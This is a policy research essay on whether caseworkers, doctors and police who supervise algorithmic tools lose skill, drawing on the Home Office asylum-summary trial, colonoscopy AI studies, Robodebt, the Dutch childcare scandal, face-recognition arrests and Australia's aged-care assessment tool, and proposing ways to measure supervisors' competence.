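People can also lose a skill, or never acquire it, without noticing. A recruit who has always seen the system's score before assessing a case has no experience of working without it to compare with. Self-reports could therefore overstate skill loss in one office and understate it in another.

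Observation avoids some of these problems. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of fieldwork in a child-welfare agency. When algorithms there worked badly, caseworkers had to do extra "repair work" to fix decisions and paperwork, with little time to do it. This took time from their other duties, but it may also have given them practice at working out what a tool had got wrong.

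Saxena and Guha also describe a simple tool, designed around caseworkers' own decisions and an understanding of trauma, that led to better outcomes for families. The agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly. This is encouraging evidence that a tool can support professional judgement, though it doesn't show whether those caseworkers, working without the tool, would have made better decisions than they did before they started using it.

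Some of the skill may lie in how caseworkers work together rather than in any one person. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, by Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, draws on a workshop with 35 caseworkers in a public employment service and interviews with five job-placement specialists. It describes how staff document cases together. If software ended the conversations this involves, the office could get worse at difficult cases even if each caseworker did as well as before on a test taken alone.

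### The Home Office's trial of AI summaries

Summaries of asylum interviews are a good case for studying skill, because the software does part of the reading that a caseworker would otherwise do. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot in two offices in 2024. In the first eight-week phase, 60 caseworkers had summaries and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had them and 15 did not. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without.

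The summaries saved 23 minutes per case, or 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. They didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, which may have limited how much they helped caseworkers navigate it. Some caseworkers said they saved little time for that reason.

Others used the summary as a refresher, which makes sense for a caseworker who conducted the interview and can compare the summary with her own memory. Many caseworkers may be in this position. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration (Tuckett, 2026), reports that 73% of 252 caseworkers surveyed said they always or often followed a model where the interviewer also decides the claim. A caseworker who takes over someone else's interview can check the summary only against the transcript.

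The evaluators also asked about over-reliance. None of the 11 caseworkers they interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions or could do so. This is weak reassurance, because a caseworker who never learns that a fact is missing from a summary won't think the omission influenced her.

Twenty-six people answered the survey, fewer than half of those who had used the tool in the first phase. Twenty (77%) said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 (42%) thought it gave the right amount of information. The often-quoted 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were therefore about six people. Their doubts may have been reasonable, since the tool had produced flawed summaries in 9% of cases.

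A check of sampled decisions found similar quality with and without the tool. However, specialists had already removed the flawed summaries, so the check shows only that vetted summaries did no obvious harm. Caseworkers have used the tool without this vetting since its rollout in April 2026.

### Error checks since the rollout

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 (22%) failed. They rechecked 56 summaries, and 30 (15% of the original sample) failed a second time, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

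The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, contrasts these results with the pilot's 9% in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The comparison is shaky because the tests differ. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. Now a summary fails if it scores poorly for consistency or the specialist thinks it isn't useful for getting to know the case.

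*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that a low score for relevance can't by itself make a summary fail the new test, even though specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary leaves out the most important facts. The 22% could therefore include some accurate but unhelpful summaries and exclude some readable ones with serious omissions.

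Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Suppose caseworkers had received only 1,000 summaries in that time, far fewer than the campaigners' estimate of about 70,000 cases implies. If 15% of those were unfit for use, caseworkers would have seen about 150 bad summaries and reported fewer than one in twenty.

Caseworkers may have noticed many more mistakes than they reported. A busy caseworker who spots one might turn to the transcript and not bother to send an email. Illingworth similarly argues that voluntary reporting always misses cases. The Home Office could learn much more by asking caseworkers to check a random sample of summaries against the transcripts, and then having specialists check the same sample.

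### What a caseworker can't see in a summary

Alsherif and Deen say that caseworkers do not have to verify AI output against the original material. According to the minister's answer on Parallel Parliament, caseworkers must read all the evidence. Both can be true, because someone can read a 50-page transcript without comparing it with the AI summary. The Home Office's regular quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered all the documents submitted with a claim, but according to Illingworth they do not cover the summary.

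In an invented example, an asylum applicant says early in her interview that she fled after a demonstration. Much later, she mentions that police have since visited her brother with a photograph of her. The summary includes the demonstration but leaves out the visit, so it reads as a complete account of a fairly weak claim. A caseworker might notice a wrong date for the demonstration if it conflicted with another document, but leaving out the visit creates no such conflict.

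Let $r$ be the chance that a caseworker reads the omitted passage in the transcript, and $k$ the chance that she recognises its importance once she has read it. Her chance of catching the omission is

$$D = rk$$

If she reads every transcript in full and recognises four in five important passages, she catches 80% of such omissions. If she comes to rely on the summaries and reads the relevant passage in only three cases out of ten, she catches 24%, even though she still recognises four in five of the important passages she reads. She has lost information but no skill, so a manager could restore her performance by giving her time to read transcripts.

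In the longer term, $k$ may also fall, because picking the important facts out of a long and confused interview is a skill she now practises much less often. If $k$ drops to 60%, she catches 18% of omissions, and going back to full transcripts would raise that only to 60%. Allegheny's caseworkers could correct faulty scores partly because they still listened to the calls and read the records, but a summary can replace that reading.

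Summaries do address a real problem, since caseworkers often struggle to find the main issues in long files. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency to see whether language models could help. They applied the models to caseworkers' notes to track families' progress towards agreed goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger.

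The models could point out some progress and some gaps in the work, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, where practitioners would most have wanted help. The researchers tested the models, not the staff, and used Llama 3.1, an older model that could run on local computers. Newer models may do better, but a summarising tool with the same weakness would be less reliable on facts that call for a skilled reader than on routine ones.

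### Asylum casework before the summaries

Poor decisions in asylum casework can't yet count as evidence of deskilling by AI. When inspectors surveyed caseworkers in mid-2025, only 6 of the 252 had used the summary tool, and the quality of decisions was already well below the Home Office's target of 75% satisfactory. The table shows Tuckett's figures from routine samples. (The last two periods overlap.)

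| Period | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory, but right outcome | Unsatisfactory, with wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

The Home Office's own analysis gives 62% for the last period, and inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. On either figure, quality seems to have been improving before the summaries were introduced. The Home Office could wrongly credit the tool for any further improvement, or critics could wrongly blame it for a decline.

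Tuckett traces the poor quality largely to recruitment, training and pressure to decide claims quickly. In 2023 the Home Office hired more than 800 caseworkers without assessing them for the skills the job requires. In the survey, 44% of respondents said they had received no mentoring, and 60% disagreed that their training had equipped them to write refusals effectively. The Home Office also could not tell decision-making units the results of appeals against their decisions, because of problems with a new case-management system.

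Staff turnover matters even more for skill loss. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months. Few of them would have stayed long enough to lose a skill over years of using software. The greater danger is that recruits never learn to analyse a transcript. Some mentors were already inexperienced at the time of the inspection, and within a few years many could themselves have learned the job with summaries.

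It may also be hard to find a comparison group of caseworkers who have not used AI. Inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters without permission, and 15% of those surveyed said they had used AI tools other than the two the Home Office provided.

### Doctors tested with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for growths in the bowel. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors in a 2025 Polish study found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced the software. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

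That is a fall of about a fifth in unaided detection. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats before-and-after comparisons like this as suggestive, because the mix of patients or other things may also have changed. He concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses are.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

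| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers removed the software, the less experienced doctors' detection rate as a group stayed above its starting level, mostly because the three who had started with the lowest rates did very few of the final examinations. If every doctor had returned to her original rate, the group's final rate would still have been about 36%.

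The trial does not rule out a modest loss of skill. Converted roughly into percentages, its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two for experienced doctors, and from a fall of about five to a rise of about seven for less experienced ones. A loss as large as the one in the Polish study therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

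Changes in the patients could also have hidden a small loss. The less experienced doctors' patients were older in the final phase, with a median age of 61, up from 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors find more growths in older patients and fewer in people with that disease. The comparison of the first and last phases accounted for differences between doctors but not for these changes in patients. The less experienced doctors were also still learning the job during the trial, which would tend to raise their scores.

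The trial offers limited evidence about long deployments because most doctors did only around 100 examinations with the software, over a period of months. The experienced doctors also detected no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

### How far the medical results apply to casework

Doctors who use this software still do the whole examination, moving the camera and watching the same images as before, with some areas highlighted. A caseworker who reads a whole file alongside a risk score is in a similar position. One who reads a summary instead of a transcript gets much less practice, so she could lose skill even if the Norwegian doctors didn't.

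Detection in colonoscopy is also much easier to measure than the quality of caseworkers' decisions. Finding more growths is generally better, so researchers can compare detection rates across similar patients without knowing exactly what each doctor missed. They can't compare rates of benefit suspensions or asylum grants in the same way, because a higher rate isn't better in itself. A test of caseworkers would need some way to establish the right answer in each case, and experts may disagree about that answer when an asylum claim depends on whether to believe someone.

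Doctors also get more feedback than many asylum caseworkers. A doctor who removes a growth can find out from the laboratory what it was, although she may never hear about the ones she missed. Many caseworkers don't even learn when a judge overturns their decision. An agency would therefore need to measure their unaided judgement before introducing software to know whether they had much skill to lose.

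Even within medicine, findings about reading images may not apply to other kinds of judgement. Sánchez found good evidence that AI helps doctors detect things in images. But he found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, which is more like deciding a complicated claim. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently set aside much good advice or failed to elicit it. In another trial he describes, doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's mistakes. Neither trial measured whether doctors had lost skill over time, but the second suggests that the training the AI Act encourages won't reliably stop people from deferring to a wrong recommendation.

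## Inquiries and case reports of errors that staff did not stop

When an automated system does enough harm, a commission, court or ombudsman may work out what staff knew at the time and what they could have done. This can show whether staff lacked the information, skill, time or authority to overrule the system. Investigators usually learn much more about information and authority than about skill, which they rarely test.

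### Robodebt's false debts

Under the scheme commonly known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded money back from benefit recipients who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. Services Australia, which now runs these payments, says the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), debts based solely on "income averaging" ended in November 2019.

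Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly figure, which the department spread evenly across the year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this assumed stable earnings, which many students and people without regular full-time hours don't have.

In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year. She then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year as A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been overpaid A$450 each time and to owe A$5,850, when she owes nothing. A similar mistake occurred in Mr Tobin's file, where the software counted real money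 in the wrong month.

A caseworker with the recipient's payslips could have resolved the mismatch in minutes. Before Robodebt, officers who found a mismatch would usually ask for payslips, from the employer if necessary. Under the scheme, recipients had to provide the evidence themselves, and might need records going back to the 2010–11 tax year. If someone didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the department used income averaging instead. From 2016, an online system did most of this without an officer looking at the case.

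Officers handled cases in the early Robodebt pilot, but they used averaging too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful, and an officer who has to apply an unlawful rule offers little protection. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* is therefore a little too simple when it says the main message of the Commission's work on automation was that there should have been a human in the loop.

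Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the commission that she had warned senior managers about false debts, but the scheme continued. The commission's report, which IDM quotes, lists suppressed concerns among the things that went wrong. Staff like Taylor evidently knew how to work out a benefit, but they lacked payslips for individual cases and authority over the rule.

Lawyers and tribunals did not stop the scheme either. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that the commissioner found no evidence that anyone passed the advice on to Human Services at the time. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt but could not stop the department from sending more. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt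 Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous individual appeals while the scheme carried on.

### Dutch parents under suspicion

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. In 2013 it adopted a "risk classification model" to pick out applications that might contain errors or fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The authority suspended payments to the selected parents and investigated them.

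An official had to review each flagged file by hand but was not told why its score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Not knowing why made review harder, but it probably doesn't explain the failure by itself. Allegheny County's caseworkers also saw scores without reasons, yet they corrected many faulty ones. They had just heard the referral call, whereas a Dutch official opened a file that the model had already marked as suspect and looked for something wrong with it.

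Until 2019 the tax authority took an all-or-nothing approach, so even a small mistake could be ruinous. A parent who had failed to pay a few hundred euros of her own share of the childcare costs might have to repay the allowance for the whole year. A reviewer could therefore get every fact right and still demand far too much, which more skill at checking files would not have prevented.

A reviewer also could not easily see discrimination from a single file. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes below €20,000. An official who opened one of these files would usually have seen a poor family, which isn't suspicious in itself. Someone could notice the pattern only by comparing the whole list with the applications that the model had not selected.

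The Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory uses of nationality in several separate processes, including risk classification. BTW Media rightly cautions that this is not a finding about every file, and that selection was not the final decision. But selection led to demands for documents and interrupted payments, so parents could suffer before any official had reached a decision.

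Parliamentary inquiries blamed institutions much more than individual reviewers. In 2024 a commission described those in power as "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights", according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023) examines shortcomings in how parliament and the courts controlled the scheme. These findings don't show how often a competent reviewer should have cleared a flagged parent.

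Compensation figures don't show how many errors officials missed, either. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. NRC relied on internal documents and seven sources close to the matter. If NRC is right, counting each compensated parent as a wrong decision will overestimate the number of missed errors.

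### Arrests after false face matches

Detectives can search for a suspect by comparing a picture from a security camera with a large database of photographs. Unlike officers who respond to live facial recognition alerts, they don't have the person in front of them, so they have time to look for other evidence before making an arrest.

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched an image from the shop's camera with an old driving-licence photograph of him. The match came with a written warning that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft, and she picked Williams. The police did not ask where he had been at the time. According to Williams, a detective who later saw him beside the picture said the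 computer must have got it wrong.

A photo line-up is a weak check because the software has already searched for people who look like the suspect. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face is a better check. As an invented example, suppose police have 100 matches, of which 50 are right and 50 wrong. If witnesses pick out 40 of the guilty people and 25 of the lookalikes, 62% of those they pick are guilty, only slightly better than the 50% that police started with. If detectives instead find out where all 100 people were at the time of the crime, and this clears 45 of the innocent ones, 50 of the remaining 55, or 91%, are guilty.

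The same gap appears in a more recent case from Florence, Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. His complaint states that department policy treated a match only as a source of leads and did not allow it to establish identity on its own, and it accuses the detective of failing to verify Vizcay Osorio's identity.

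In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling doesn't establish that the detective did what Osorio alleges. If the allegations are true, the detective had the authority to reject the match, and anyone who looked could have found the information that would have cleared Osorio.

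A Washington Post investigation, summarised in OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), found a similar failure in at least eight wrongful arrests, in which police relied on facial recognition software without checking alibis or other evidence. This looks more like complacency or automation bias than deskilling, since checking an alibi doesn't take unusual expertise. But an outsider can rarely tell whether a detective forgot to check, had no time, or thought the match made checking unnecessary.

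In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. She spent about six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026).

Counts of known wrongful arrests based on false face recognition matches differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented American cases as of March 2026. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists at least fourteen. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counts Robert Dillon, who sued in June 2026, as the fifteenth person arrested this way.

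The true number is probably higher, because police often don't have to disclose that they used face recognition. Some arrests become known only when someone sues years later, so the rising count doesn't necessarily mean detectives are getting worse at checking matches.

Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023. If wrongful arrests stop, that could be because detectives check matches better or because they have far fewer to check.

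### Australian assessors who may not change the result

The Australian government has openly removed the power to override its Integrated Assessment Tool, which since 1 November 2025 has set how much home support an older person receives under the Support at Home programme. An assessor talks to the person and answers the tool's questions, and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels. An assessment delegate, the official who legally makes the decision, then approves the result.

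Assessors had expected more say. HelloCare (2025) reports that official guidance from May 2025 let them accept or adjust the tool's result. But according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, government officials later told a Senate inquiry that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If so, the guidance was out of date when the department issued it.

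*Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, confirms the change. Its talking points told managers that assessors "must" accept the level the tool computed for ongoing home support. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life support. The papers cite section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each level.

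The software still had an override function, which prompted users to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the organisations that employ assessors. Department staff also prepared a response to the objection that it was "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", saying that assessors still exercised judgement when they filled in the tool.

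These assessors appear to have had enough time and information to notice some problems that the algorithm ignored, but no authority to change the funding level. An assessment of someone with complex needs could take up to three hours, though assessors did about 24% of assessments by phone. They could also record details in free-text boxes, which the algorithm doesn't use.

The government's main reason was inconsistency. Greg Pugh, a senior department official, told senators that people with similar needs had received very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors had approved the highest level of the old home-care packages in about 20–25% of cases nationally, but in as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds.

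This is a serious argument, and the Swedish employment study shows that overrides can make decisions worse on average. But regional differences don't show which assessors were wrong, and money can go unspent because people can't find a carer. To justify removing the override, the department needed evidence that its tool made better decisions than assessors who could overrule it.

The evidence in the department's papers doesn't go that far. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed data from about 22,000 trial assessments in 2023, mainly to judge whether the data were suitable for building a tool that would work alongside human funding decisions. It advised running such systems for a period before they directly affected funding. It also said it had not examined whether the tool would be good enough to replace a human decision-maker.

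In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The inquiry did not establish how often the tool was wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt commission's 56 recommendations, on explaining and auditing automated decisions. The government had accepted all 56, at least in principle.

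Reviews of individual decisions give only a rough idea of the error rate. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had received about 800 requests for review and completed 181, changing the decision in 24 (13%). Liao, writing for a consumer guide to aged care, reports 92 decisions affirmed and 132 (59%) varied or set aside. Her total is only 43 higher but includes 108 more changed decisions, so extra reviews can't explain the difference. The two counts must cover different decisions or define a change differently. People who request a review are also more likely than others to have received a bad result.

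The government has partly retreated. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes a new function that lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment but not overrule its result. This should help when someone has entered a wrong answer. But an assessor could also be tempted to change correct answers until the tool produces the level she wants, as some Polish caseworkers did.

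In July 2026 the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore human oversight, although the governing Labor Party voted against it. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the aged care minister promised a separate mechanism instead. By late October the government expected to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. The Ombudsman wants delegates to have a broader power to replace any result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.

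A delay affects delegates' skills as well as fairness. By January 2027 delegates will have spent 14 months approving funding levels they could not change, and some recruits will never have set one themselves. If the government then restores the override, it shouldn't assume that every delegate will be ready to use it.

Disability support may raise similar questions. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards software that generates a budget after an assessment of someone's needs. How far planners could change that budget would matter more than whether one attended the assessment.

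### Errors that never reach an inquiry

People investigate these cases because something went badly wrong. They don't appoint a royal commission when a caseworker notices a false debt and cancels it, so we can't tell from failures alone how often supervision works.

The fifteen known arrests don't show what share of false matches police caught, because nobody has published the number that American detectives considered and dropped. If police received 20 false matches in all and acted on 15, they caught 25% of the errors. With 150 false matches, the same 15 arrests would mean they caught 90%, and with 1,500, 99%.

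Inquiries are also better at finding some causes than others.

| Case | Information | Skill | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Often no payslips | Some staff recognised the error | Unclear | None over the averaging rule |
| Dutch childcare benefits | No reasons for the score | No test | Unclear | Little room under the all-or-nothing approach |
| Williams and Osorio arrests | Obtainable, but police apparently didn't seek it | No test | Unclear | Free to reject the match |
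| Australian aged care | Direct contact with the older person | No test | Up to three hours for complex cases | None over home-support levels |

Investigators who work mainly from documents and testimony would tend to find problems with authority and information rather than loss of skill, even if loss of skill were common. An order to accept every result leaves a memo and a missing payslip leaves a gap in the file, but a decision by a caseworker who no longer knows how to assess a claim looks much like any other. Investigators would also hear more from staff who recognised an error and objected than from staff who never noticed it.

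These cases provide almost no evidence about whether staff became worse at their jobs while using the software. Australia seems to have no record of how often delegates challenged the tool's result, since officials at the Senate hearing could not give a number.

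## How a supervisor's competence could be measured over the years

An agency needs to test how well its caseworkers decide cases before the software arrives, and to repeat the test for as long as it uses the software. If it starts testing only after something has gone wrong, it has no earlier results for comparison. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say it isn't yet clear what competencies supervisors of benefits software need, so agencies will have to monitor whether their chosen approach works.

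Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking human oversight. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether staff have had training and whether the system has a stop button. This costs little, but an agency could pass without its caseworkers catching a single error. In the second, people supervise the system for a while, and testers record whether they override its wrong outputs. These tests give direct evidence, but they need money and people who know how to run experiments, and the results from one office may not apply to another.

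### A baseline before the launch

A few months before the launch, the agency could take thirty closed files, remove the decisions and ask every caseworker to decide the cases without the software. Experts would agree on the right answers beforehand. The scores would show how accurately caseworkers decide different kinds of case unaided. With twenty caseworkers and twenty minutes per file, the test would take 200 hours of caseworkers' time, plus the experts' time. The agency can't collect this evidence later, because after the launch everyone will have worked with the software.

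People often try harder in a test than in their everyday work, so the baseline shows what caseworkers can do rather than what they usually do. The agency should therefore compare it only with later tests given under the same conditions and marked in the same way. Even a change of examiner can spoil the comparison. In 2010 fewer American airport screeners passed their annual proficiency tests at the first attempt. Officials attributed this to government staff having taken over the marking from a contractor and being less flexible, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the GAO, the US government's audit office.

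### Known errors among real work

After the launch, the agency can use seeded test cases. A tester copies a closed file like Mr Tobin's, changes the names and dates, and attaches a recommendation that she knows is wrong. She attaches correct ones to other test files, so that a caseworker who learns to recognise test files can't score well by overriding all of them. The files then go into the ordinary queue. The system records what each caseworker decides and which documents she opens, and stops the case before any letter or payment goes out. The caseworker learns the right answer afterwards.

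Planting known errors among a caseworker's real cases measures the detection rate and the false override rate under working conditions. Airports have used a similar method for at least twenty years. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests this as a model for keeping people alert when they supervise automated decisions.

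*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which someone tried to smuggle a real prohibited item in a bag. Screeners who found more of the fictional threats were also more likely to find the real items. This is good evidence that seeded errors can measure a skill that matters outside the test.

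The scores still overstated how well screeners detected real threats, because screeners found a larger share of the fictional ones. One likely reason is that some images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged one in three images unrealistic. Average scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images before. A benefits agency would face both problems. Caseworkers might notice that test claimants never telephone, or remember a letter about back pay from the previous year's test.

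Test cases take little of the caseworkers' time. If twenty caseworkers each spend eleven minutes a week on one, the team loses less than four hours a week. Writing realistic files takes longer, and the agency has to keep replacing them. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images every year. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) recommends a large library that represents the items screeners need to find. This is harder for an agency, because it can't write tests for kinds of error that nobody has thought of. If its library contains only payroll mistakes, for example, the results won't show whether caseworkers notice an omission from an asylum summary.

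Seeding test cases with wrong recommendations also probably makes the measured detection rate higher than it would be in an office without them. If the tool errs in 1% of cases and the agency adds the same number of errors, caseworkers see twice as many wrong recommendations and may look for them more carefully. Airports seed test cases partly for this effect.

Forecasts need a different kind of test case, because a tool's estimate that a defendant has a 10% chance of absconding may have been reasonable even if he absconds. A tester can imitate the accident in Allegheny County, where missing data distorted the scores. The tester takes an old file and deletes a parent's earlier investigations from the data the software receives, but leaves them in the records the caseworker sees. The resulting score is wrong whatever later happened to the family.

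### Simulators and time away from the job

Airline pilots take recurrent checks, usually in a simulator, where an examiner can simulate an engine failure without endangering anyone. Automation is one reason to check them, since test results for pilots who rely on it are consistent with some loss of skill. An agency could test caseworkers in a similar way on a training copy of its case system. This would suit rare and complicated failures, such as a week without the software or an update that corrupts every score. But caseworkers would know they were being tested, so the results wouldn't show how closely they usually check ordinary flags.

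Under American rules in 2016, an airport screener who found too few fictional threats in a month had to take more training. One who failed a covert test had to stop doing the tested task until retrained. Anyone who hadn't screened for 15 days also had to retrain before working alone again, according to GAO. None of the laws on caseworkers discussed earlier has an equivalent. A caseworker who has only confirmed or rejected flags for two years may not have made an unaided decision in that time, but nobody would think to retrain her because she has never been absent.

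### Some cases without a recommendation

The agency could also hide the recommendation for a random 2% of live claims. A team of twenty that decides 800 claims a day would decide 16 of them unaided. If each takes 20 minutes instead of 11, the team loses about two and a half hours a day, which is less than 2% of its time. Experts would later check these decisions and similar ones made with the tool.

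Having caseworkers decide some current claims without the tool measures their unaided accuracy under the usual interruptions and deadlines. It also shows whether the tool improves decisions, and gives caseworkers some practice. If they do well in a classroom test but badly on these claims, they probably lack time or motivation more than skill.

The results will mislead the agency if caseworkers can work out the hidden recommendation. A caseworker who sees a claim near the top of the list knows that its score is high, so the agency should place the claims with hidden scores randomly in the queue. It should also choose those claims at random. The western American county that provided scores in the morning but not in the afternoon ended up with groups of families that differed in other ways. An office that already assigns cases almost at random, as in Sweden, can compare caseworkers with each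 other fairly, but it can't learn from this how any of them would decide without the tool.

### Expert review of accepted and overridden cases

Test cases cover errors that the agency has thought of. To find others, experts have to reopen real cases, including those in which the caseworker accepted the recommendation. Reviewing only the overrides can't reveal the errors that caseworkers missed, though it is easier because there are fewer overrides and they come with reasons.

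Those errors take a lot of expert review to find. Suppose a team receives 10,000 recommendations, of which 1,000 are wrong. It overrides 700 of the wrong ones and 450 of the right ones. It accepts the other 8,850, including 300 that are wrong. Experts who review 300 acceptances at random will find about ten of those missed errors. Even if they also review every override, they can only conclude that the detection rate is probably between 57% and 83%.

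Experts make mistakes too, and even a low error rate can distort the measurement. If they misjudge 5% of files, they will wrongly count about 15 of the sound acceptances in that sample as missed errors, which is more than the team actually missed. The team will then seem to catch about half of the tool's errors, although it catches 70%. At least two experts should therefore review each apparent miss and some of the apparently sound acceptances.

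The experts also shouldn't see the recommendation or the caseworker's decision, because either could influence them. The EDPS describes a similar safeguard, in which two people judge a case at the same time without knowing each other's view. It also warns that sampling usually finds an error only after the decision has taken effect. An agency could review some cases before it sends the letters, though this would cause a short delay.

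### Recruits before and after the launch

To find out whether new staff are learning the job, the agency should compare people with the same length of service. In the third year, it could give the baseline test to caseworkers who joined 18 months earlier and so have always had the tool. It would compare their unaided scores with those of caseworkers who had 18 months' service when they took the test before the launch. This requires almost nothing extra if the agency recorded everyone's start date.

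Changes in recruitment, training, pay or the rules can distort the comparison. A later group might do better or worse because the agency selected its recruits more or less carefully, not because of the software. The agency could reduce the problem by testing recruits on their first day and comparing how much each group improves. It would have to start testing the earlier group well before the launch.

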